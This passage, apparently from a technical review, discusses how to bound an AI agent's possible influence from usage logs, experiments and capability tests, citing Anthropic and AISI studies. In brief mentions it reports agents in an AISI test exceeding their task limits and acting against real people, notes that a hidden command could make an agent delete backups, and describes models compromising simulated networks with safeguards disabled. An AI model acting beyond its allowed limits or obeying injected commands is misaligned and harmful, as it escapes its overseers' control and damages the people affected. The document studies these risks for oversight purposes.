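A lower limit leaves open how much more an agent could do. For a single step, we can derive an upper limit if we know how many actions the agent never tried. Let C be the capacity of the tried actions and m the number of untried ones. Then

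C ≤ capacity ≤ log₂(2^C + m)

The lower limit holds because a policy doesn't have to use the untried actions. The capacity equals C if each untried action has the same effects as some tried one.

The upper limit follows from a formula in the founding paper of information theory. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, considered symbols that fall into several groups, where noise never causes a symbol in one group to look like a symbol in another. If group n has capacity Cₙ on its own, the capacity of all the groups together is

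C = log₂ Σ 2^(Cₙ)

Capacity is greatest when every untried action leads to an outcome that no other action produces. The tried actions then form one group with capacity C, and each untried action forms its own group. A single action offers no choice, so each of these groups has capacity 0 and adds 2⁰ = 1 to the sum, and the m untried actions together add m.

No other assumption about the untried actions can give a higher figure. Suppose an observer of the outcomes also learns, after each decision, which group the action came from. This extra information can't lower the mutual information, and it makes the groups impossible to confuse, as Shannon's formula assumes. The capacity without the extra information therefore can't exceed the limit.

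For the office agent, C is log₂ 3 and m is 1, so the upper limit is log₂(3 + 1) = 2 bits. With 13 untried tools it would be log₂(3 + 13) = 4 bits. The workspace agent, which gives advice or runs scripts, has a capacity of 0.142 bits. If it also has one tool it never used, such as one for exporting files, its capacity could be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.07 bits.

| Agent | Untried actions | Lower limit (bits) | Upper limit (bits) | Upper limit if there are no new outcomes (bits) |
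|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| Office | 13 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 1.58 |
| Office | 1,000 | 1.58 | 9.97 | 1.58 |
| Workspace | 1 | 0.14 | 1.07 | 0.86 |
| Workspace | 2 | 0.14 | 1.63 | 1.00 |

The last column adds the assumption that untried actions can't produce any kind of outcome missing from the log. In the office, this reduces the range to a single value, because the log contains three outcomes, which can carry at most log₂ 3 bits, and the tried tools already reach that limit. For the workspace agent, the assumption narrows the range but still leaves more than one possible value. The only two outcomes are that a file changes or that it doesn't, and the tried actions influence this imperfectly. An untried tool that always changed a file would raise the capacity to 0.86 bits without producing a new kind of outcome.

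An investigator who reports 1.58 bits as an estimate is making an assumption about the deletion tool that is false and that nothing in the office log supports. Evidence for or against the assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as the tool's description, its source code or the permissions on the backup server. If the permissions allowed the agent to rename files, send emails and book rooms but nothing else, the single figure of 1.58 bits would be justified.

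Unlike capacity itself, the upper limit depends on how the investigator counts actions, so registering one untried tool under nine names raises m from 1 to 9. A command line has a practically endless number of untried inputs. Because of the logarithm, doubling m adds at most one bit, but an investigator who counts every possible command separately will still get an upper limit that means very little.

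More data narrows only part of the range. Based on the workspace log of 1,000 decisions, the capacity of the tried actions could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.21 bits. With one untried tool, the full range is therefore about 0.09 to 1.11 bits. A much longer log from the same agent would narrow the full range to 0.14 to 1.07 bits at best.

### The chance of reaching a harmful state

For a harmful state, the relevant measure is its reachability, the highest chance of reaching it that any available action offers. Write p* for the highest chance among the actions in the log. An untried action could have any chance from 0 to 1, so

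p* ≤ highest achievable chance ≤ 1

For the workspace agent and forbidden changes to files outside its own folder, p* is 0.40, the rate of such changes after scripts. With one untried tool, the highest achievable chance of such a change is between 0.40 and 1. For the office agent and the loss of the backups, p* is 0, so the range is 0 to 1, the same as it would be without the log.

A single untried tool is enough to raise the upper limit to 1, so the number of untried tools makes no difference. Lowering the upper limit requires learning something about every one of them. The lower limit can still be useful. If the company tolerates external changes after at most 10% of decisions, a lower limit of 0.40 is already too high, and the investigator can recommend restricting scripts without knowing what the other tool does.

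The range is narrower for a particular target policy if that policy seldom uses untried actions. Suppose a new version of the workspace agent would call the untried export tool in 5% of decisions, run scripts in 10% and give advice in the other 85%. Scripts and advice contribute 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0825 to the rate of external changes. The export tool contributes between 0 and 0.05, so the overall rate is between 0.0825 and 0.1325.

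Economists call limits of this kind Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who introduced them in 1990. They require only that the outcome has a known minimum and maximum. Their width is the difference between these two values, multiplied by the probability that the policy takes an action the log contains no information about.

### Narrowing the range with smoothness

An agent may have taken an action in some situations and never in others. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use the situations where the action did occur to narrow the range for those where it didn't. They assume that an action's average outcome changes only gradually between similar situations:

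|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

Here μ(x) is the action's average outcome in situation x, and d(x, x′) is the distance between two situations. The Lipschitz constant L is the fastest rate at which the investigator allows μ to change with distance.

Suppose a rule prevents the workspace agent from running scripts in folders that more than ten people share. In folders with exactly ten people, external changes follow 40% of scripts. If each additional person can shift the rate by at most 2 percentage points, the rate in a folder with 15 people is between 30% and 50%. In a folder with 40 people, the rate could shift by up to 60 points, so the assumption no longer rules out any rate from 0% to 100%.

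To bound the value of a policy, Khan and colleagues split it into two parts. They estimate the part with overlap from the log, by weighting or with the doubly robust estimator. For each situation without overlap, they derive limits from all the logged situations and keep the tightest. The lower limit for situation x is

the largest value of m(xⱼ) − L × d(x, xⱼ)

where m is a fitted outcome model and xⱼ runs over the logged situations in which the action had some chance. They prove that, with enough data, the resulting range is as narrow as the assumption permits. In general, finding such limits means solving a large optimisation problem, but they show that this formula is its exact solution, which makes the method fast enough for ordinary datasets.

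They tested the method on two real datasets in which they simulated the missing actions. The first contains 1,299 examples from yeast, each with eight measurements and one of four labels. An action was a guess at the label, and the outcome was 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The logging policy was the same as the target policy, except that it never made a guess that had a probability below 5% under the target policy.

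This test shows that L is hard to choose. With L = 1, the fitted model broke the assumption in nearly every sample of 2,000 or more, so the method produced no range. With L = 5 and samples of 10,000, the range contained the true value 98.4% of the time, allowing a margin of 0.01. But L = 5 is a weak assumption, because two examples that differ by 0.2 in a single measurement, on a scale from 0 to 1, place no limits on each other. In samples of 1,000, even the Manski bounds contained the true value only 75% of the time, although their assumption was true by construction. These ranges don't account for sampling error, so an investigator with a short log should widen them.

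The second dataset comes from Yahoo's front page, which showed visitors randomly chosen news articles in 2009. Khan and colleagues used one hour of visits. They pretended that visitors who scored 0.5 or less on a certain measure had seen only the more promising half of the articles, and discarded the records that didn't fit. They then asked what the click rate would have been with a lower threshold, so that some of these visitors saw every article. They could check the answer because the articles had originally been chosen at random.

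A fitted model without bounds overestimated the click rate. With L = 1, the smoothness ranges were 73.5% narrower than the Manski bounds for the threshold furthest from the log and 91.5% narrower for the nearest. For the larger values of L, the smoothness ranges consistently overlapped the confidence interval from the random data.

Khan and colleagues suggest starting from the decision and working out how smooth the outcome would have to be to support it, rather than fixing L in advance. If a website's staff wanted a click rate of at least 4.5% before adopting a threshold of 0.3, for example, the data would guarantee this only if L was at most 0.5. The staff could then judge whether that was plausible. Logged outcomes that change faster than a proposed L allows show that it is too small, but no log can establish that L is large enough, because the outcome may change faster where there are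 no data.

For AI agents, the assumption is often doubtful. Khan and colleagues caution that an outcome may not be smooth when situations differ by category, because the average outcome can differ greatly between categories. Many of the differences that matter to an agent are categorical. The same command may be harmless on a test server and destructive on the live one, and the two situations can differ by a single word in a configuration file. An L large enough to allow for this would impose no limits. Describing situations by many measurements, such as the hundreds of numbers in a text embedding, also makes the limits loose, because most situations are then far from one another.

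Smoothness across situations also doesn't help with an action that the agent never took. The office log contains no situation in which the agent deleted the backups, so there is nothing to extend to other situations, and the full range remains. Khan and colleagues mention other researchers who assume smoothness across actions instead. This makes sense for drug doses, since 11 milligrams probably has an effect close to that of 10. An agent's tools have no such natural order, so we can't use this assumption to infer the effect of deleting backups from the effect of renaming files.

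Other assumptions may suit agents better. Khan and colleagues also derive limits from monotonicity, meaning that the outcome never falls as some feature of the situation rises. If external changes never become less likely as more people share a folder, the rate in a folder with 40 people is at least 40%, however abruptly it rises. This gives a lower limit where smoothness gave none, but leaves the upper limit at 100%.

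Stronger assumptions can also replace the range with a single estimate. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) uses situations recorded at an earlier time. Even if the logging policy never takes an action in a user's current situation, it may have taken that action for other users who started from the same earlier situation. *DOLCE* therefore computes the importance weights from the earlier situation, where overlap can hold. The estimate is correct on average if, given the earlier situation and the action, the outcome model's errors don't depend on the current situation. This condition is weaker than requiring a correct model, but it applies to exactly the cases missing from the log. An action with zero probability in every current situation also has zero probability given any earlier one, so the method can't help with the backups.

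In *Bellman--Whitney Envelopes*, Saravanan and Salla work backwards from the last step to extend the smoothness ranges to agents that take several steps. When there is only one step, their range is the same as the smooth one-step range. They also sort actions into those that are certainly good, certainly bad or left ambiguous by the data. This sorting may be the most useful result for agents, because a range too wide to serve as an estimate can still rule an action out.

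### Whether the bounds are too wide to use

One objection is that these ranges are often too wide to support a decision. A company that asks how likely it is that its agent could destroy the backups learns little from the answer "between 0 and 1", which it could have given without collecting any logs. An estimate that rests on a dubious assumption at least gives people a number to plan with.

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) reply in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* that the correct answer is a range when the log lacks the necessary actions. They write, "Reporting a bound as a point estimate is the failure." Their survey compares how different sciences draw conclusions about one process from records of another, and shows that the problem isn't unique to AI. Climate scientists who estimate how much global warming contributed to a heat wave have never observed the same climate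 without warming, so they rely on models, physical constraints and reported bounds. Chen and colleagues describe the logs of language-model agents as another case of missing actions, made worse because users and tools change between training and deployment.

This reply shows that a wide range can be honest, but not that it is useful. A better answer to the objection is that some questions have narrow ranges even when others don't. For example, two candidate versions of the workspace agent might both call the untried export tool in 5% of decisions. The first would run scripts in 20% and give advice in 75%, and the second would run scripts in 10% and give advice in 85%. The rate of external changes would be between 0.1175 and 0.1675 for the first version and between 0.0825 and 0.1325 for the second. Although these ranges overlap, the first version's rate is higher by exactly 0.035, because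 the export tool adds the same unknown amount to both rates and that amount cancels when they are subtracted.

Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, gives the general rule. If π and π₀ are two policies and outcomes lie between l and u, the width of the range for the difference between their average outcomes is

W = (u − l) × average over situations of Σ |π(a | s) − π₀(a | s)|

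where the sum runs over the untried actions only. The width is zero when both policies use each untried action equally often in every situation, even if nobody knows how well either policy would perform.

Li ran experiments that resemble the case of agent logs. One set simulated office work, such as reading documents and closing support tickets, with eleven tools. When the logging policy never used three of them, Li's software reported that the value of any policy relying on those three was not identified. The software could still estimate the value of policies limited to the tools in the log, but those policies did worse at the work. The best learned policy scored 0.36, compared with 0.51 when the log covered every tool.

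A second set used 1,930 tasks from a public benchmark in which a program must choose the right software function or decline to act. A correct call earned 1 point, a wrong call lost 1 point, and declining earned nothing. In five runs, Li hid a quarter of the functions from the logging policy and compared new policies with a simple text-matching one. The bounds on the difference in score were on average 0.13 points wide for a policy trained with the doubly robust method, and 0.21 for one that declined whenever the log lacked its preferred function. Declining made the comparison less certain because the text-matching policy still used the untried functions, so their unknown effects no longer cancelled out.

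Li also tried a policy that kept the old choice unless the log covered both the old and new choices. The bounds then had zero width in all five runs. Even so, in all 15 runs on these tasks, sampling error was too large to certify that a new policy was better than the old one.

Cancellation helps in choosing between two versions of an agent, but not in estimating how much an agent could change compared with doing nothing. The inactive baseline uses no tools, so nothing cancels, and the range still includes all the uncertainty from untried actions.

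A range can still guide further work, because its width depends on identifiable actions. In the office example, the whole gap between 1.58 and 2 bits comes from one tool. Finding out what that tool does, from its source code or from one trial on a copy of the system, would narrow the range to a single number.

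## The view that only experiments show what an agent could do

On this view, to find out what would happen if an agent behaved differently, someone has to make it behave differently and record the results. The office agent's deletion tool is a typical case, because a single trial would settle what it does, while more logs would not. The argument draws on a theorem about causal models and on the limits researchers have met when studying real agents through usage records.

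### What the causal hierarchy theorem proves

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, sort questions about a system into three layers, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first layer covers what one would see, the second covers what would happen if one set an action, and the third covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

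Anyone who knows the system's structural causal model can answer all these questions. The model has an equation for each recorded variable, which gives its value in terms of other variables and unrecorded background factors. It also gives the probabilities of those factors. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value. Investigators normally have only the data that the equations produce, and two models can produce the same data but imply different effects for the same intervention.

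Suppose an agent sends payment reminders for half of a company's unpaid invoices. Half of the customers who get a reminder pay within a week, and so do half of the others. In one environment, reminders have no effect. In another, half of the customers always pay, a quarter never pay, and a quarter pay only if reminded. Because of some factor missing from the log, the agent reminds all the customers who never pay, half of those who always pay, and none of those who pay only if reminded. Both environments produce the same log. If somebody made the agent remind every customer, 50% would pay in the first environment and 75% in the second. The numbers come from Bareinboim and colleagues' example of a medical treatment.

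The agent's reminders changed nothing in either environment, so its exercised influence on payments was zero. Its capacity is zero in the first environment and about 0.05 bits in the second. The log does rule out some answers, because it shows that a quarter of all customers received a reminder and paid, and half received none. The share who would pay if everyone got a reminder must therefore be between 25% and 75%. Knowing the order of events doesn't narrow this range, because the reminder comes before the payment in both environments.

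The causal hierarchy theorem states that the layers "almost never" collapse. For a given model, a layer collapses into a lower one if every model that matches the given model on the lower layer also matches it on the higher one, so that the answers to the lower layer's questions settle the higher layer's. To define "almost never", Bareinboim and colleagues treat models that agree on all three layers as one and represent each as a point in a space, with a finite list of numbers as its coordinates. The points where any collapse occurs have measure zero, so a model picked at random from any smooth distribution over this space has zero probability of being one of them.

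There are still exceptions. If a coin flip sets one variable and a second variable always copies it, experiments are enough to answer every question in the third layer. Such exceptions may be common in software, because engineers design it rather than draw it from a smooth distribution. But they only help with the step from experiments to the third layer. Bareinboim and colleagues show that collapse never happens in the step from observation to intervention. If the recorded variables depend on one another, a rival model in which a single unrecorded factor determines them all can produce the same data. In that model, setting one variable doesn't change any other. If the variables are independent, a rival model can include an effect that doesn't show in the data, as in the reminder example.

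*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves a companion theorem that uses a different definition of a negligible set. The theorem implies that no statistical test could verify that a collapse had occurred.

None of this proves that experiments are always necessary. The theorem covers every possible rival to the true model, including those an investigator has good reason to reject. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result and go on to study when observations are enough. If we can assume that the reminders and the payments have no hidden common cause, we can reject the second environment, and the log gives the correct answer of 50%. The theorem does establish that such an assumption must come from outside the data.

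### What Anthropic learned from usage records

The AI company Anthropic has much better access to records of its agents than most investigators will have. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, uses two sources. One is Claude Code, the company's coding agent, whose sessions the researchers could follow from start to finish. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which lets customers build its models into their own software. The API data cover thousands of customers, but only one call at a time. For privacy reasons the researchers couldn't inspect the underlying records, so they had Claude classify them, for example by scoring each tool call for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10.

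The researchers measured how long Claude Code worked on each turn before it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Anthropic compared these figures with an estimate from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes at the time. That is how long the agent ran, whereas METR's figure measures a task's difficulty by how long a person would need. An agent that did five hours of human work in 20 minutes would match METR's estimate and still produce a short turn. METR also tested the model without human interaction or real consequences,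 while Claude Code pauses for feedback and users interrupt it.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". Two findings from the usage records support this. The longest turns lengthened steadily, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that model ability wasn't the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious tasks. Between August and December, the agent's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks also doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

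The conclusion is plausible, but the usage records support it only indirectly. Growth would also look steady if people took several weeks to trust each new model with harder work. A better model may also finish sooner, and its shorter turns could hide a jump in ability. The staff figures show that the agent did better with less help, but not how it would have done without any. Finding out how much autonomy a model can handle requires giving it that autonomy, as METR did in its tests. The five-hour estimate is also out of date. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, cites results that imply a doubling every 4.2 months on software tasks. At that rate, five hours would grow to about a day within ten months.

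The API data also gave the researchers no reliable way to link separate calls into sessions, so they couldn't see how single actions combined into longer sequences. They couldn't tell whether actions were real. For instance, they didn't know whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, and they believe many apparent thefts of data were evaluations. They also couldn't see what happened downstream, where a person may have reviewed the work of an agent that appeared to act alone.

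These gaps affect even an estimate of exercised influence. Claude classified 0.8% of the tool calls in the sample, or about 8,000, as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure overstates how much the agents changed if many of those calls were simulated, and understates it if some calls that looked reversible were steps towards something permanent.

### What newer records add

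The missing sequences are now available for some coding agents. *AgentLogs* (2026) is a dataset of 635,886 sessions in which these agents worked on 40,565 popular public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It records each session step by step, whether the agent succeeded or failed, and links it to the code changes the agent proposed. An investigator can follow an agent's actions in order and see how developers responded.

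Those responses affect how much influence an agent has. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 coding sessions by Baumann and colleagues, who found that only 44% of the code agents wrote survived into the final saved versions. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) notes that a developer's comments can start the agent on a new round of work, whereas a coding benchmark contains a single run per task. Measuring influence by the amount of code an agent wrote would therefore overstate its lasting effect, and looking only at the first round might miss later changes.

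How much an agent does also depends on who is using it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. A typical instruction led to about five actions when it came from a novice and about 12 when it came from an expert, and this gap appeared within every kind of work. A log that came mainly from novices would therefore poorly show what the agent does for experts. Even in this larger study, Anthropic couldn't observe whether people later used or discarded the code.

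Outside researchers usually see less. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which three groups, including METR, studied roughly 250,000 conversations. They wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation and received only the resulting categories and percentages. A badly worded question could lead Claude to sort conversations into misleading categories, and these errors were hard to detect because nobody could read the conversations.

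More records of the same kind can't supply a comparison that never took place. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR had to estimate the missing half. Experiments on how much AI speeds up work were becoming more expensive because working without AI had become so costly. METR therefore tried a cheaper method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compared these estimates with the time people actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13, but only the time spent with AI was observed.

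Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports both an observational and an experimental comparison. Researchers recruited social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents and gave a random 400 of them access to Claude Code for two months. They also followed about 250 who had adopted coding agents by choice. The voluntary adopters produced more research than the non-adopters. In the experiment, the group given access had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group after six months, but hadn't submitted or posted more papers.

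Someone who saw only the first comparison might credit the agents with papers that productive researchers would have written anyway. But the true benefit for voluntary adopters could be larger than the experiment suggests, because they had chosen to use the tools and had started earlier, and because six months is a short time to finish a paper.

### Tests that set the conditions

In a capability test, the investigator chooses the task, tools and permissions, and so can examine actions that no ordinary user requests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. A log of the same models answering office email would probably contain no evidence of this ability.

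One reply is that tests differ from deployment. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and it states that the results don't reflect performance with the safeguards on, as they are in public use. The test is therefore evidence about what a different policy could do with the same kind of access, and much weaker evidence about what the public version would do. A deployed agent's behaviour also depends on its users. In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%, but experienced users also interrupted it more often. A test without users can't reproduce this. Anthropic's view is that neither capability tests nor usage data alone give a complete picture.

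Experiments can also do harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in one test went beyond the limits of their task and acted against real people. On a live system, the experiment may itself cause the harm people fear, as it would if a company deleted its only backups to learn what losing them would do.

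Finally, a test may not bring out everything a model can do. Getting a model to perform at its best is called elicitation, and it depends on things like the instructions, the tools and the amount of computation allowed. When Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete one simulated network, AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily show the model lacked the skill being tested, because it had got stuck on a different part of the exercise. Its performance on AISI's simulated networks was also still improving when it reached the computation limit. A newer version of the model later completed the same network in 3 of 10 attempts. That success may reflect changes to the model as well as better elicitation, but either way the earlier failure was a poor guide to what would soon be possible.

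Like a log, a successful test gives a lower limit on how much influence an agent could have, but the limit from a test is often much higher. A failed test doesn't give a firm upper limit. That has to come from facts about the environment, such as the agent's permissions.

### Adding a little randomness to harmless choices

A company can also experiment on a deployed agent by making a small share of its harmless choices at random, much as Yahoo did with its news articles. Suppose that with probability ε the software around the agent ignores its choice and picks one of K permitted tools, each with the same probability. The logging policy b then becomes

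b′(a | s) = (1 − ε) b(a | s) + ε / K

Every permitted tool now has a probability of at least ε / K of being chosen in every situation, so overlap holds for any policy limited to these tools. The random choices have no hidden common cause with the outcome, because nothing about the situation influenced them. In the reminder example, some random reminders would reach the customers who pay only if reminded, and 75% of the customers who got a random reminder would pay. The investigator would then know which of the two environments was real. The software has to record which choices were random, since the others may still depend on something missing from the log.

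The method is safe but slow. If an agent picks one of 16 tools at random in 0.1% of its decisions, 100 random uses of a given tool take about 1.6 million decisions on average. Because the number varies by chance, an investigator who wants to be 95% sure of at least 100 needs about 1.9 million. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day would take 160 days to reach 1.6 million, while a large group of identical agents that together make a million a day would take less than two days. Even 100 observations give only a rough answer, as they did for the workspace agent's scripts.

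Choosing evenly among the tools is wasteful if the log already contains plenty of reliable data on most of them. If only one tool needs more data, every random choice can go to that tool, and 100 observations then take 100,000 decisions instead of 1.6 million. But the number of decisions rises tenfold if the investigator wants 100 observations in each of ten equally common kinds of situation. Particular sequences of random actions occur even less often, so observing them also takes more decisions.

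An experiment can reveal more if it also records what the agent would have done without randomisation. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, by Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, proposes a form of randomisation that takes account of the agent's intended action before choosing the one it carries out. The intended action may contain information that the rest of the log lacks. Suppose an agent tends to send an email when a customer sounds angry, but the log has no measure of anger. An investigator could compare the effect of random emails in cases where the agent had intended to send one with their effect in cases where it hadn't, and so learn whether emails work differently on angry customers.

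Language-model agents pose an extra difficulty because they usually read a record of their own earlier actions. An agent may notice an action it didn't choose and try to undo it. Over a longer horizon, the measured effect would include the agent's reaction to the interruption as well as the effect of the tool.

The most serious limitation is that random choices among harmless tools provide data only about those tools. Somebody has to decide in advance which tools are safe enough to include, and a tool that deletes the backups would be excluded. Even after 1.6 million decisions, the bounds on the office agent's chance of destroying the backups would still be 0 and 1. Dangerous tools have to be tested on a copy of the system, where the differences between tests and deployment matter again.

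A company could randomise permissions instead of single actions, for instance by drawing lots to decide which teams' agents receive a file-export tool first. Each agent would then use the tool in its own way over whole tasks, so the comparison would include effects that take many steps to appear. However, each team would count as only one independent observation, so there might be only 20 observations even if the agents made millions of decisions.

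### Natural experiments

Sometimes an event that nobody planned as an experiment changes an agent's options for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the office agent's email tool fails for three hours and the agent leaves messages in a chat channel instead. An investigator can compare complaints about the orders the agent handled in those hours with complaints about similar orders from just before and after.

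An outage shows what happens when the agent loses a tool it relies on, and it may also push the agent towards tools it seldom uses. An outage of a tool the agent never used is uninformative, because it doesn't change what the agent does. The comparison is misleading if something besides the loss of the tool affected complaints. For example, the staff's own email may have failed at the same time, or a rush of orders may have caused both the outage and the complaints.

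When teams get access to a tool at different times, logs can provide evidence about a tool that was previously missing from them. Suppose the sales team's agents receive the export tool in March and the finance team's agents receive it in May. Between February and April, the share of decisions followed by an external change rises from 8% to 13% in sales and from 9% to 10% in finance, which doesn't have the tool yet. The estimated effect of the tool is the difference between the two increases, 5 − 1 = 4 percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

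The estimate assumes that, without the tool, the rate in sales would also have risen by 1 point. This would be wrong if the company gave sales the tool first because the team was about to begin a large project. An investigator can check whether the two rates moved together in earlier months. If they did, the assumption is more credible but still unproven. If many teams receive the tool at different times, it is best to compare each with teams that don't have it yet, because the effect may still be growing in teams that do. The 4-point result reflects how the agents chose to use the tool, so it could be far below what they could do with it.

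Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied people rather than agents, using differences in when employees adopted new AI tools. They followed the same employees over time and found that output rose with adoption. Comparing people with their own earlier work removes lasting differences between them, such as skill. But employees may adopt a tool just as they begin a project that suits it, and their output might then have risen without the tool. If the company had assigned the starting dates at random, the dates would not have depended on the projects.

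## Did the agent ever take the actions that matter?

The approaches differ first in how they depend on overlap, the condition that every action the target policy may take also had some chance of appearing in the log. Reweighting requires overlap, while measuring exercised influence always satisfies it. When overlap fails, an investigator has to report a range or run an experiment. But an action can be missing from a log for several reasons, which have different implications for what the agent could do.

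### Impossible actions and rare ones

*Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) distinguishes two ways overlap can fail in a medical study. The violation is deterministic if some members of the population could never have received the treatment, and stochastic if they could have but nobody like them in the sample did. A study of how pregnancy affects the heart violates overlap deterministically if it covers everyone, because many people can't become pregnant. Penicillin for patients with a penicillin allergy is a less clear case. Doctors have a rule against prescribing it, but they sometimes make mistakes, so the probability of treatment is tiny rather than zero.

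Actions can likewise be missing from an agent's log for different reasons. The permissions on a backup server may reject every deletion. Training may have taught the model to avoid deletions, which is closer to the penicillin rule. Training alone seldom makes an action strictly impossible, because a language model gives every token some positive probability, but software that discards the least likely tokens can. Or the agent may never have encountered a situation that called for a deletion.

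The office agent's log would look the same in all these cases, but the agent's possible influence would differ. If the permissions block the deletion tool, the capacity is 1.58 bits, and no new instructions can raise it. If only training prevents the deletion, the capacity is 2 bits, and a stranger's hidden command might be enough to cause the deletion.

Zivich and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with a sample of 246 people, in which all 15 members of one group took a certain action. In one possible population, members of that group can't avoid the action. In another, 1% of them do. Zivich and colleagues call a sample like this from the second population "unlucky", but there is an 86% chance that all 15 people drawn from that group would take the action. They conclude that only background knowledge can distinguish the two explanations.

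A longer log can fill a gap left by chance, but not one left by a prohibition. A statistical model can also fill a gap left by chance by borrowing data from similar groups, if its assumptions are right. In the same example, one machine-learning method gave usable probabilities when each of its subgroups had to contain at least ten people. With a minimum of five, it could estimate a probability of zero, which makes the weight undefined.

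### What the estimators return for a missing action

Suppose the workspace agent had given advice in all 1,000 decisions, and 50 external changes followed. For the policy "always run a script", the weight of a script would be 1/0, which is undefined, but the software never calculates it because the log contains no scripts. Every logged decision is advice and has a weight of 0, so the weighted estimate is 0. An investigator could mistake this for evidence that scripts never change other people's files.

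The doubly robust estimate is no better. Its correction comes from logged scripts, so without any, the estimate is just the outcome model's prediction, and that model was fitted without any examples of them. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* gives a small example in which a patient's later score equals the earlier score, plus 1 if the patient received treatment, and nobody in the data received it. A model that predicts the earlier score for untreated patients and 0 for treated ones fits these data perfectly but would be wrong about every treated patient.

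A partial gap is harder to notice. Suppose a new policy runs scripts in half of its decisions and gives advice in the rest. If external changes follow 40% of scripts and 5% of advice, the true rate is 0.225. The weighted estimate is only 0.5 × 50 / 1,000 = 0.025, because the log contains advice but no scripts. The new policy therefore appears to cause half as many changes as the old one, when it actually causes 4.5 times as many. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the weighted estimate falls short by exactly the average outcome that the missing actions would have contributed, here 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20. More data from the old policy doesn't reduce this error.

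Whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on how the investigator codes the outcome. Counting the decisions after which no file changed gives 0.5 × 950 / 1,000 = 0.475, which implies that files change after 52.5% of decisions. The two estimates, 0.025 and 0.525, are the ends of the range that the bounding approach would report.

The average weight can reveal this problem. It should be about 1 if overlap holds, but here it is 0.5 because the log lacks half of what the policy does. Many investigators divide the estimate by the average weight to make it more stable. Here that would give 0.05, which is the rate for advice alone, and the rescaled weights would average 1, so the check would no longer reveal the problem.

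### What a count of zero establishes

If an action never appears in the logs, that puts an upper limit on how often the agent takes it. If the agent takes the action with probability p in each of n independent decisions, the chance that it never occurs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons reporting a series of operations without complications, and describes it as suitable for more than 30 cases.

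If an agent never deletes the backups in a million independent decisions, its rate of doing so is below about 3 in a million. A large group of agents making a million decisions a day could still delete them up to about three times a day. The limit would be the same whether the tool did nothing or destroyed the company, so it doesn't measure the effect of a deletion.

The limit applies to the mix of situations in the log. If only 100 of the million decisions involved a full disk, the situation most likely to prompt a deletion, the limit for full disks is about 3%. Decisions within a task also tend to be related, so if the million decisions came from 20,000 tasks and the agent's behaviour hardly varied within each one, the safer limit is 3/20,000, or about one task in 6,700.

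*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that anyone who reports zero events should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. An agent that never called the deletion tool might still have deleted backups with a script, which a count of calls to that tool would miss.

### Why detailed records make overlap harder

Reweighting requires the log to contain every common cause of the action and the outcome, so there is good reason to describe each situation in detail. But D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* that more detail also makes overlap less likely, because it makes the agent's choice easier to predict, and a perfectly predictable choice leaves no overlap.

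An investigator can use a proven limit on prediction to check whether the agent almost never takes one of two actions in some situations. If each action has a probability of at least η in every situation, no method can predict the choice between them correctly more than 1 − η of the time. So if a classifier predicts from the record of a situation whether the workspace agent will run a script, and is right 99.9% of the time, one of the two actions has a probability of 0.001 or less in some situations. To evaluate a policy that always takes that action there, the investigator would have to give any logged instance of it a weight of at least 1,000.

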